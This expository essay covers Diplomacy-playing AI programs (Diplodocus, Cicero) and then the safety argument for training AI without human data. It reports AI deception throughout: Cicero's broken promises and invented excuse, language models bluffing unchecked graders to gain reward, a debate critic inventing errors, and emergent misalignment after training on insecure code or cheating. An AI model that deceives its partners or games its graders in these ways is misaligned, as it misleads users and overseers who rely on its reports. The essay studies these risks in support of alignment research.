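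Starting from human play helped, but the advantage shrank as self-play continued. The human-initialized program scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4 per cent after 300,000. When the team also let the proposed moves change during training, the score was 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 per cent after 300,000. The program was learning to play well with its own copies in ways that made it worse at playing with others.

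### A penalty for straying from human play

Imitation keeps a program close to human conventions, but it tends to produce weak play, because a network that copies people's moves does not reproduce the planning behind them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in an algorithm called piKL. Each player i looks for the strategy πᵢ that maximizes

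uᵢ(π) − λ KL(πᵢ, τᵢ),

where uᵢ(π) is the player's expected payoff when everyone follows their current strategies. The *anchor* τᵢ gives the probability that a person would choose each action, as estimated by a network trained on human games. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

piKL penalizes the program for straying from a reference strategy based on human play, which keeps it near conventions that human allies will recognize. DeepNash and Ataraxos learned with similar penalties, but their purpose was to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies.

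If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a. Suppose people choose a familiar order 90 per cent of the time and an unusual one 10 per cent, and the program estimates that the unusual order is worth 0.02 more, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

| λ | Probability of the unusual order |
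|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | more than 99.99% |

With a moderate penalty, the program departs from human habits when it has a lot to gain but follows them when two options are about equally good. This helps in the North and South example, where both conventions work equally well and a player only needs to know which one the ally will follow.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation. Against six imitators, it scored about 1.4 times as much as an imitator did. With λ at 0.001, which gave human play only a small influence, piKL slightly outscored search without a penalty and predicted human orders better.

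Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called Diplodocus using the penalty throughout self-play (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). People differ in how closely they follow habit, so each simulated player draws a random value of λ in every round of the calculation. After the first turn of a game, these values range from 0.0001 to 0.1. Diplodocus then uses the lowest value to choose its own orders. It expects other players to act more or less like people and looks for a strong response to them.

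The anchor is a *human model*, a part of an AI system that represents how people think, what they want or how they act. The anchor predicts people's moves but does not explicitly describe their motives. The poker and Stratego programs had no such model because they were built on the assumption that opponents would play much as the programs did.

### Two hundred games with people

The Diplodocus team organized a tournament of 200 games, each with six people and one program. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that one player in each game was a program, but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour instead of by results to discourage cheating. Four programs played 50 games each: DORA, two versions of Diplodocus trained with different penalties, and BRBot, which was trained to play as well as possible against a model that imitated human players.

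| Program | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranking includes everyone who played at least five games. A human player came second, with an average score of 25 per cent over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

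The evidence that human data helped is stronger. Diplodocus-High beat DORA's score by 14 percentage points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, less than the standard error, so the tournament alone does not show that piKL was a better way to use human data than BRBot's simpler one. The gap was larger in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent against a mixed group and BRBot scored 18 per cent, with standard errors of about 1 point.

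DORA's 13 per cent is close to an equal share. DORA did not do as badly among people as human-trained programs had among six DORAs. But it was only about average in the full game, even though it had beaten leading players in the two-player variant. Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and each named one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

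### How Cicero negotiated

In 2022, Meta's research team extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, presented Cicero, a program that exchanges private messages with the other six players. Self-play alone would be very unlikely to produce English. In earlier experiments, programs that learned to communicate through self-play completed their tasks but developed language that people could not interpret.

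Cicero wrote messages with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on internet text and then fine-tuned on human games from webDiplomacy. The full collection contained 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included a total of almost 13 million messages. Human games also supplied the anchor for the planning that Cicero used to predict and choose moves.

A model that only imitated messages could write plausible proposals that had nothing to do with Cicero's plans. The team therefore trained Cicero's dialogue model to write messages that each fit an *intent*, a set of moves for the sender and the recipient. They first had to label millions of human messages with the moves each one implied. The moves that players actually made were unreliable labels, because a player might have lied or later changed plans.

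The team dealt with lies by training a separate model to predict moves, using only situations where a lie detector judged that a player had been honest about their orders. Because players could also change their plans later, this model saw the conversation only up to the message it was labelling. On a small test set, its labels matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

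During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. It uses the board, its conversations and piKL to predict what the other players will do.
2. It chooses a move for itself. For the recipient of a message, it considers the moves that player might plausibly make and picks the one that would help Cicero most.
3. The language model writes a message to fit these moves.
4. Several filters check the message and may discard it.
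5. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it repeats the planning. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest move.

Messages from other players changed Cicero's predictions, but it did not automatically treat them as true. In one example, Cicero, playing France, suggested that England call off their fight. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85 per cent probability that England would withdraw, so Cicero pulled back its own fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack and kept up its defences. When England offered to leave only if Cicero moved two armies out of important positions, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept the armies in place.

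One filter, a group of 16 classifiers, caught 83 per cent of nonsense messages in a small test. Another checked whether messages contradicted the planned moves. It caught 65 per cent of the contradictions in its test set while discarding 24 per cent of all messages. A third estimated how the other players would react to a message and rejected it if their reactions would make Cicero's planned move less successful. This was meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to its target.

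Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. The organizers had not told them that they were playing a program. Cicero scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five, it came second. The researchers suspect that the five-minute limit on negotiation each turn helped to disguise Cicero's mistakes.

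### The dispute over its honesty

Lying is common in Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They base this on how its planned moves control its messages. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93 per cent of its messages consistent with its plan, even before filtering.

Park and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from messages in Cicero's games. As France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to help England defend the same area. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite an agreement not to, and later said it had expected Russia to attack first. In another game, a technical failure stopped Cicero from responding for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

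These examples may have different causes. The girlfriend story had nothing to do with Cicero's moves, so human data is the most likely source. People in online games give such excuses, and the language model had learned to imitate their messages. The "truthful" selection of games did not prevent this because the team used it to train the model that labelled messages with moves, while the language model learned from the wider collection of messages, including lies.

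The attack on Russia could have resulted from a change of plan. Cicero recalculates its plan after every message, so it can make a sincere offer, receive news from another player and then choose a different move. Nothing in its design makes it keep the promise or warn the ally. An ally who relies on the promise is hurt even if it matched Cicero's plan at the time.

Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan does not explain the North Sea promise, because Cicero had already agreed on the invasion with Germany. They call this premeditated deception. But the order of the messages does not show that Cicero planned to create a false belief. A message could contradict Cicero's plan and still get past the filter, which missed about a third of contradictions in testing. It could also concern a later turn. Cicero plans its own move for the current turn, but the future moves in an intent come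 from a model that imitates people. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which moves Cicero had planned when it sent each message.

Planning still contributed to the deception. Cicero chose the moves it predicted would serve it best, including attacks on players who trusted it. The filter that protected its plans also favoured concealment. Suppose Cicero plans to attack England and generates two possible messages, an honest warning and a friendly remark about Russia. The filter would discard the warning because England would respond by defending itself, but it could let the friendly remark through. Cicero can therefore mislead England even though no part of the program was designed to lie.

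However, Cicero did not learn to lie by trial and error, the way the poker programs learned to bluff. Its self-play contained no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Training never rewarded a false promise for leading to a better result. Cicero's ability to write false statements came from human data, and some of its honest statements became broken promises when it changed its plans. Planning determined when an attack was worthwhile and which messages gave too much away. Nobody has established how often each of these was responsible when Cicero misled another player.

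### What the messages contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied Cicero's communication in 24 games with people. They trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compared these with the players' final orders. They counted any commitment a player did not carry out as broken, even if the player had changed plans without saying so. They also asked the human players to mark their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies.

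Cicero won nearly every game, including games against top players, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. Players could also reliably tell which opponent was Cicero, unlike players in the 2022 league, who hadn't been told to expect a program. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says Cicero's messages repeat what Diplomacy players have said before and do not reflect its actions. His claim conflicts with the high consistency the Meta team measured, but the team compared each message with Cicero's plan at the time, which could have changed by the end of the turn.

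The 2024 findings are consistent with both earlier claims about honesty, because Cicero can be more honest than most Diplomacy players and still break important promises. "Largely honest" describes how often its messages were true, whereas Park and colleagues asked whether it had learned to deceive at all. Cicero's overall honesty matters less to an ally than whether it keeps its promises when it would gain by breaking them.

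Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages in a given game were ordinary English, only information about moves, or random messages from old games. Information about moves was the most useful kind, but it added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

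This supports their conclusion that Cicero's strength came mainly from strategy, but it is an imperfect test of how much messages matter in games with people. Copies of Cicero already share expectations about how to play, so they may have less to gain from talking. The result also does not mean that human data was unimportant, because even without sending messages, Cicero relies on human games to predict other players and to keep its own moves close to human conventions.

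### Why six-player poker was different

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without human data, so a game with more than two players does not necessarily require it. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may have been enough because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. A poker player can bet, call or fold without coordinating with anyone, and the rules forbid secret alliances. An opponent who plays in an unfamiliar way often loses money as a result. In Diplomacy, an ally who gives an unexpected order can ruin a good attack for both players.

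DORA's results support this explanation. On the same map and with the same rules for moving units, self-play was enough to beat top players when there were only two sides, but not when players needed allies. The problem appeared in games without messages, so language was not the cause. Bakhtin and colleagues note that programs trained by simple self-play in Hanabi also perform poorly with people or human-like partners, even though all players share the same score.

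The difference between poker and Diplomacy is one of degree, however. In multiplayer poker, one player's choices can still move winnings between two others, and no theorem guaranteed that Pluribus would win. No one has proved that playing Diplomacy well with people requires human data. Researchers have had some success in simpler games making self-play programs more compatible with unfamiliar partners, but by 2022 none of these methods had been shown to compete with people in a large cooperative game. Most of the evidence for using human data in Diplomacy comes from closely related programs built by overlapping teams at Meta.

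### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models offer another way to bring human knowledge into the game. They have learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they can understand a proposal in English without special training on Diplomacy messages. At first, they had more trouble understanding the board. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning, included a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy. Of the models tested, only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o finished it. Some otherwise strong models, such as o1-mini, could not attack other powers' units to gain supply centres.

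A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without further training. Much of the work went into describing the board clearly in text. With the improved description, a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably complete games. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. This suggests that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers presented the game, not just from poor strategy. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so neither shows what the best current models can do.

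Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, instead trained a language model specifically to choose moves. A turn in Diplomacy involves too many combinations of orders to consider at once, so their program chooses orders one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. They trained it towards an equilibrium strategy and report that it outperformed Cicero with 1.5 per cent as much training data. That figure does not include the text the language model had already learned from. DipLLM shows that a program can need far less training data specific to Diplomacy, but not that it can do without human data.

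## Judging a safety argument that rests on training without human data

Cicero could write false promises because it had learned English from people. Some safety researchers hope to prevent such problems through *restricted training*, which leaves out almost all material about people. The poker and Stratego programs learned to bluff under similar conditions, so their results are relevant to this idea.

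### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI system that designs a public transport network for a new city. The developers test it on invented data, and its designs look good to them. If the system has a model of what people approve of, the designs may look good only because they suit the reviewers. The developers' impression is better evidence that the designs are good if the system models only transport.

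Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and every good one passes review. If the system has no information about its reviewers, perhaps one in ten bad designs also passes, and 91 per cent of the designs that pass are good. If it has learned what reviewers overlook, and eight in ten bad designs pass, only 56 per cent of those that pass are good. Kumar and Garrabrant say that human models make audits less independent. In their comparison, a high exam mark is good evidence that a student knows the subject if the student studied the subject itself, but weaker evidence if the student studied past papers.

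Some of the problem remains even when human models are left out, because developers who keep repairing a system until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from training because it acts far less often.

They also worry that a buggy system might hide its activity or manipulate people, which they think is much easier with a good psychological model of humans. A system that mistakenly pursued the opposite of its goal would also do less harm if the goal concerned abstract puzzles rather than what people want. They do not claim these arguments settle the matter, but they want more research on safe systems without human models.

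Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a proposal of this kind called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure that the model is not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger expects that such a model could not trick people "to nearly the same extent" as one with complex models of human behaviour.

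Hubinger also lists weaknesses in the plan. The best possible solver of science problems would probably have goals that conflict with people's, so the plan depends on the model never modeling the world outside its problems. Even a model that meets this condition could create another model that does model the outside world. STEM AI also could not help with research on aligning AI with human interests, because its safety comes from not modeling people. It might produce technology that makes other powerful systems easier to build without making them safer.

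### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agrees with much of this reasoning but doubts that the plan can succeed. His first objection is about usefulness. People want only a few of the vast number of ways an AI system could behave. Picking out the right ones takes a lot of information about what people want, and a system with that information understands people well enough to model them. A system without it can only do tasks that someone can specify exactly. Its developers would have to accept this limit while competitors built more useful systems. Shah thinks that is realistic only in unusual circumstances, such as strong global coordination or one developer being far ahead.

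Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how a superb theorem prover would lead to a better future, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

Shah's other objection is that checking a system's answers may not be enough to catch dangerous reasoning, so people may also need to give feedback on how it reaches them. That feedback reflects how people think, so a system trained on it learns about people. Shah guessed that it might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, though he admitted making up the number. It would make almost no difference for a sales system, which has to understand customers anyway. But if developers withhold this feedback, the system has to discover how to reason by itself, and may do so in ways that people find hard to follow.

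Garrabrant now thinks oversight is the best argument for his side. He doubts that researchers will be able to tell whether a system is modelling people for a legitimate purpose or trying to manipulate them. It may be easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, so a ban on all modelling of people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

Recent work supports his pessimism about detecting deception. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open-source language models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely did better than models simply prompted to look for lies. STEM AI also requires detecting thoughts about people, and this result does not show that those would be any easier to detect.

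Both sides favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Shah thinks STEM AI could be the safer option for systems somewhat more capable than people. But a far more capable system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it could do so quickly.

### Four claims in one argument

"Training without human data makes AI less deceptive" can mean at least four things:

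1. A system trained without human data will not learn a deceptive strategy.
2. Such a system will not be able to deceive people effectively.
3. Such a system will not be skilled at persuading people or negotiating with them.
4. If a system does learn to deceive during training, it will do so only in the setting where it learned.

Neither proposal makes the first claim. Kumar and Garrabrant say that knowledge of people makes manipulation easier, and Hubinger says that a model without that knowledge would be less able to trick us. These are weaker versions of the second claim and suggest a weaker version of the third. Both proposals predict that the model would be less able to deceive people, not that it would be unable to.

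Neither proposal explicitly makes the fourth claim, though STEM AI depends on the model's thoughts staying within its training problems. Developers of game-playing systems come closer to doing so. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes a language model trained to play Werewolf, a game in which some players lie about their identities. It calls the model's bluffing "fundamentally different from real-world deception", but adds that developers should make sure the bluffing stays within games, which implies that it might not stay there by itself.

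### Bluffing without knowledge of people

If bluffing counts as deception, the poker and Stratego results refute the claim that a system trained without human data will not learn a deceptive strategy. The result does not depend on a particular algorithm. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) trained two programs against each other, one using CFR and the other a deep Q-network (which learns by estimating the value of each action), and both bluffed.

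Systems trained without human data can also deceive people effectively within a fixed game, as DeepNash did when it bluffed experienced Stratego players. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success in a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game based on the digits in players' hidden numbers. Its program, Solly, learned through self-play and played at an elite human level, winning more than half of its hands. Solly also outperformed leading language models, even though they had learned from huge amounts of human writing.

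In the three-card game, bluffing at the equilibrium rate against a caller who always folds raises the bettor's winnings from 0.50 to 0.75 a hand, and exploiting the caller's habit raises them to 1.00. The bettor can therefore get half of the possible gain from bluffing without knowing anything about this caller, but needs to know the caller's habit to get the rest. The proportions would differ in other games, but the example is consistent with the proposals' actual claim, that a system that knows less about people is less able to deceive them.

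Defenders of restricted training can also reply that a game supplies most of what a deceiver needs. The rules of Stratego specify what can be hidden, what an opponent will see and how the opponent can respond, so a program that plays millions of games against itself learns about situations it will also meet against people. But deceiving an engineer about the safety of a bridge would require knowing what the engineer was likely to check, what would seem suspicious and which explanation would reassure them. Success at Stratego is little evidence that a system trained only on physics could do this.

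Training a system without human data may offer less protection if another system can use what the first one learns. Dewey and colleagues found that language models played Liar's Poker better when given Solly's strategy as a guide. A model that can talk to people can thus use a bluffing strategy that was learned without human data.

### How far Diplomacy supports the argument

Results from Diplomacy give limited support to the claim that a system trained without human data will be bad at persuasion and negotiation. When playing with people, DORA did worse than programs that had learned from human play, and Cicero needed human text to negotiate.

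DORA could not send messages, so its results show that it had trouble with human allies' conventions but don't show that it was bad at persuasion. A system that has never encountered English cannot persuade anyone in English. The important question is how quickly it would learn once it had contact with people, which none of the Diplomacy experiments tested.

Human text does not guarantee social skill either. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters for winning games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which a hidden minority works against the rest of the group. In Werewolf, the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

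The models improved more clearly when the researchers rewarded a specific skill. One model's accuracy at identifying which side each Avalon player was on rose from 55 to 78 per cent. If models that can already use English learn so little from winning, a system trained without any human text would probably learn to persuade even more slowly. The evidence for this is weak, since the models were small and trained against other language models, and the paper describes one of its results as a placeholder.

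### When the grader becomes the opponent

Even in mathematics, something has to grade the system's work during training. A grader that knows less than the system can end up in the same position as the caller in the three-card game, who can't see the bettor's card. This risk may be easy to miss because mathematics has no opponent to bluff and a proof is valid no matter who reads it.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied such a case in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). A language model judges a computer program "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input that makes the program fail, which the grader can test. The grader cannot confirm "correct", because tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. The grader therefore gives a reward b for every "correct" answer, and a reward r for every "buggy" answer whose input makes the program fail.

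Suppose the program is buggy and the model finds a working input with probability p. An honest attempt earns an average reward of pr, while falsely answering "correct" always earns b, so bluffing earns more on average when b is larger than pr. If r is 1 and the model succeeds 70 per cent of the time, it earns more by calling buggy programs correct whenever b is above 0.70.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction on code, school mathematics and logic puzzles. In mathematics, the unchecked answer was "I don't know". In the logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, and the researchers deliberately left one of the two answers unchecked. They measured honesty as how often the model gave the honest answer when the unchecked one was wrong.

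When pr/b was above 1 at the start, no run ended with honesty at 20 per cent or below. When it started below 1, honesty usually collapsed, but in four runs on the logic puzzles that started at 0.95, it fell at first and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. Practice had raised the model's success rate, so honest attempts earned more reward. In four comparison runs, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start. Getting better at the puzzles no longer increased the reward, and honesty collapsed in all four.

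Raising the reward for honest answers helps only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, the two code models recognized only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs, because they had learned to call too many programs buggy. In the logic puzzles, rewarding only answers that the checker had verified worked better, and models trained this way stayed between 90 and 99.5 per cent honest.

On one version of the logic puzzles, a probe fitted before the training could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after honesty had collapsed, so the bluffing models had not simply lost track of it. All the models had learned from human text before the experiment, so the experiment does not show what a system trained without human data would do. But the comparison between b and pr does not involve people, so such a system would face the same incentive.

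*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also studied mathematics with a poorly informed judge. One model solved problems, another criticized its solutions, and an AI judge used the debate to assess them. The researchers told both models to misbehave and then trained them with rewards. The solver abandoned its instructions and began solving problems correctly. But when the judge was weak, the critic bluffed and invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed it. Since the critic was following instructions, the experiment shows that training failed to remove its bluffing, not that training caused it.

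A human reviewer can create the same problem. The simulated robot hand described earlier had only its reviewers' approval to learn from, and it still learned what they could not see. So if a developer uses human judgements to grade a system trained only on science, the grades give the system some information about people, including where their judgement fails.

### Whether deception spreads beyond its training

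A Stratego network can output only Stratego moves, so its bluffs cannot spread to other activities, but a general system that writes text or code does not have this limit. Most of the recent evidence on whether deception spreads comes from language models, but many of these models deceive before anyone trains them on a game.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine leading models publicly announced their moves in six simple games and could then privately choose different ones. They did so in about 57 per cent of scenarios. In the simulation in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44 per cent of agents' declarations about their next move were dishonest when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when they had permission. *Four Bridges* (2026) found that every leading model it tested deceived without being told to, at rates from 6 to 100 per cent.

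These rates come from games in which deception can help a player, so they do not measure how often the models would deceive an ordinary user. Some of the deception may also be role-play. Smith and colleagues note that a model may treat a fictional scenario as an instruction to play a deceptive character, without really trying to mislead anyone.

Training for competitive success can increase deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences:

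| Simulated contest | Improvement | Increase in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

Deception increased even when the researchers told the models to be truthful. But each increase occurred in the same kind of contest the model had trained for, so these results do not show that deception spreads to unrelated tasks.

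*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its agents developed strategies in one competitive scenario and then used them in nine unfamiliar ones. Deceptive strategies transferred better than honest ones, possibly because an agent can invent claims in any scenario, while an honest argument needs facts that fit the situation. However, all the scenarios were competitive, so the experiment did not test whether the agents became less honest in cooperative work.

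*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, and tested them on other games, including one called Truth and Deception. This design is good for testing whether skill carries over to new games. But a model that plays a deception game well is not necessarily less honest with its users, and measuring that honesty would require a separate test.

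The clearest evidence that bad behaviour can spread comes from tasks other than games. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. According to their abstract, which Simon Willison quotes on his website, the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in response to requests unrelated to coding. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of such misbehaviour at about 20 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with zero before the training.

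Other experiments measured deception more directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that dishonesty and deception increased in all four language models trained on data that included harmful or incorrect answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks. As training continued, it became more deceptive when questions required tools it did not have, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

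Learning to bluff at poker might not have this effect, because bluffing is part of the game. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* supports this possibility. It studied models that learned to cheat during training, and found that telling a model cheating was acceptable in that situation stopped the behaviour from spreading to other kinds of misconduct. The researchers compared this to Mafia, a party game in which friends lie to each other and nobody thinks worse of them.

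Reassuring results like this also call for caution. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

### Why human text limits what these experiments show

All of these language models had learned from human writing before the experiments began. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of emergent misalignment, in which a model learning from text develops internal features that represent different kinds of characters, including dishonest ones. Narrow training on bad behaviour then strengthens the features for dishonest characters, which affects the model's behaviour in general.

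In four models, they found that such training strengthened features related to deception and manipulation. When they strengthened individual features directly, up to 62 per cent of a previously well-behaved model's responses became misaligned. If this explanation is right, deception may spread in language models because of something the models learned from people. A poker program's training includes no dishonest characters, and the program has no such features to strengthen.

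*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that language models' training data contains many examples of people achieving goals through deception. An experiment can therefore show that a model is capable of deception, or that its deception persists or spreads, without showing that the model invented the strategy.

Removing some of this text has not solved the problem so far. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose initial training data differed in what it contained about AI. All four developed emergent misalignment after further training on each of three narrow sets of bad advice, such as incorrect medical advice. But their initial data still contained plenty of writing about people, so the study did not test restricted training.

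The more hopeful evidence has the same limitation. Telling a model that cheating is acceptable may work because the model has learned from people about games, permission and rules. A system trained only on mathematics might not understand the difference between permitted and forbidden cheating. We therefore cannot tell from the experiments on language models whether deception would spread more or less in a system that had never learned from human text.

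A more direct test would train two networks from scratch without any human text. One would learn a bluffing game, and the other the same game with all cards visible. Both would then learn a logic task in which they could either prove an answer or claim it without proof. If the network trained on bluffing made more false claims, that would be evidence that deception can carry over from one task to another without human data. The researchers would need to match the networks' logical ability, since a network that is worse at finding proofs would gain more from bluffing.

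### Checking a proposed training domain

Knowing that a system was trained without human data is not enough to predict whether it will learn to deceive or whether its deception could affect people. The game results suggest checking the training domain for five features. Other agents, hidden information and opposed payoffs make deception worth learning. A way to reach people and a wide range of outputs make that deception more likely to cause harm outside training.

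The answers differ greatly between a theorem prover trained with a proof checker and a simulated market:

| Check | Theorem prover | Market simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | None | Buyers, sellers and competitors |
| Hidden information | None that matters, because the checker sees the whole proof | Costs, product quality and plans |
| Opposed payoffs | None, if only valid proofs earn a reward | Often, because a higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer |
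| Channel to people | Mathematicians may read the proofs | Real customers, if someone uses the trained system |
| Range of outputs | Formal proofs | Prices, or possibly free text |

The theorem prover gives little reason for concern as long as it stays within these limits. A false proof earns no reward because the checker examines every step, and the system cannot influence its reward in any other way. This is much stronger protection than the absence of human data.

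Small changes to the system can weaken the safety argument. If the system can also claim that a statement has no proof, and earns a reward without having to support the claim, it has the same opportunity to bluff as the models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment. If it translates people's questions into formal language, it might prove an easier statement than the one they meant, and they might not notice. If it earns rewards for explanations that people find convincing, the reviewers become the other agents, and they may know less than the system does. Theorem libraries used for training may also contain names and comments written by people, so a developer would need to check those.

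A market simulation can teach deception even if it contains no human data. Suppose each item a seller offers is equally likely to be good or bad, and only the seller knows which. A good item is worth 4 to a buyer and a bad one is worth 1. The seller can charge 3 or 1 and has no production costs. An honest seller charges 3 for good items and 1 for bad ones, and earns an average of 2 per sale.

If the seller also charges 3 for half of the bad items, one third of the items at that price are bad, and the average item at that price is worth exactly 3 to the buyer. The seller earns 2.50 per sale if buyers accept any price at which they do not lose on average. Charging the high price for a bad item works like betting with a queen in the three-card game, and self-play could discover it in the same way.

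The simulation may still contain nobody who can be harmed, but the danger increases if a company uses the trained system with real customers, or if the system can write product descriptions as well as set prices. Before allowing either, developers could measure honesty separately from profit, as Cohen (2026) did for language models acting as buyers and sellers. They could also make product quality visible to simulated buyers, which would remove this reason to mislead them. Restricting the system to setting prices would not be enough, because the seller in the example misled buyers using only a price.
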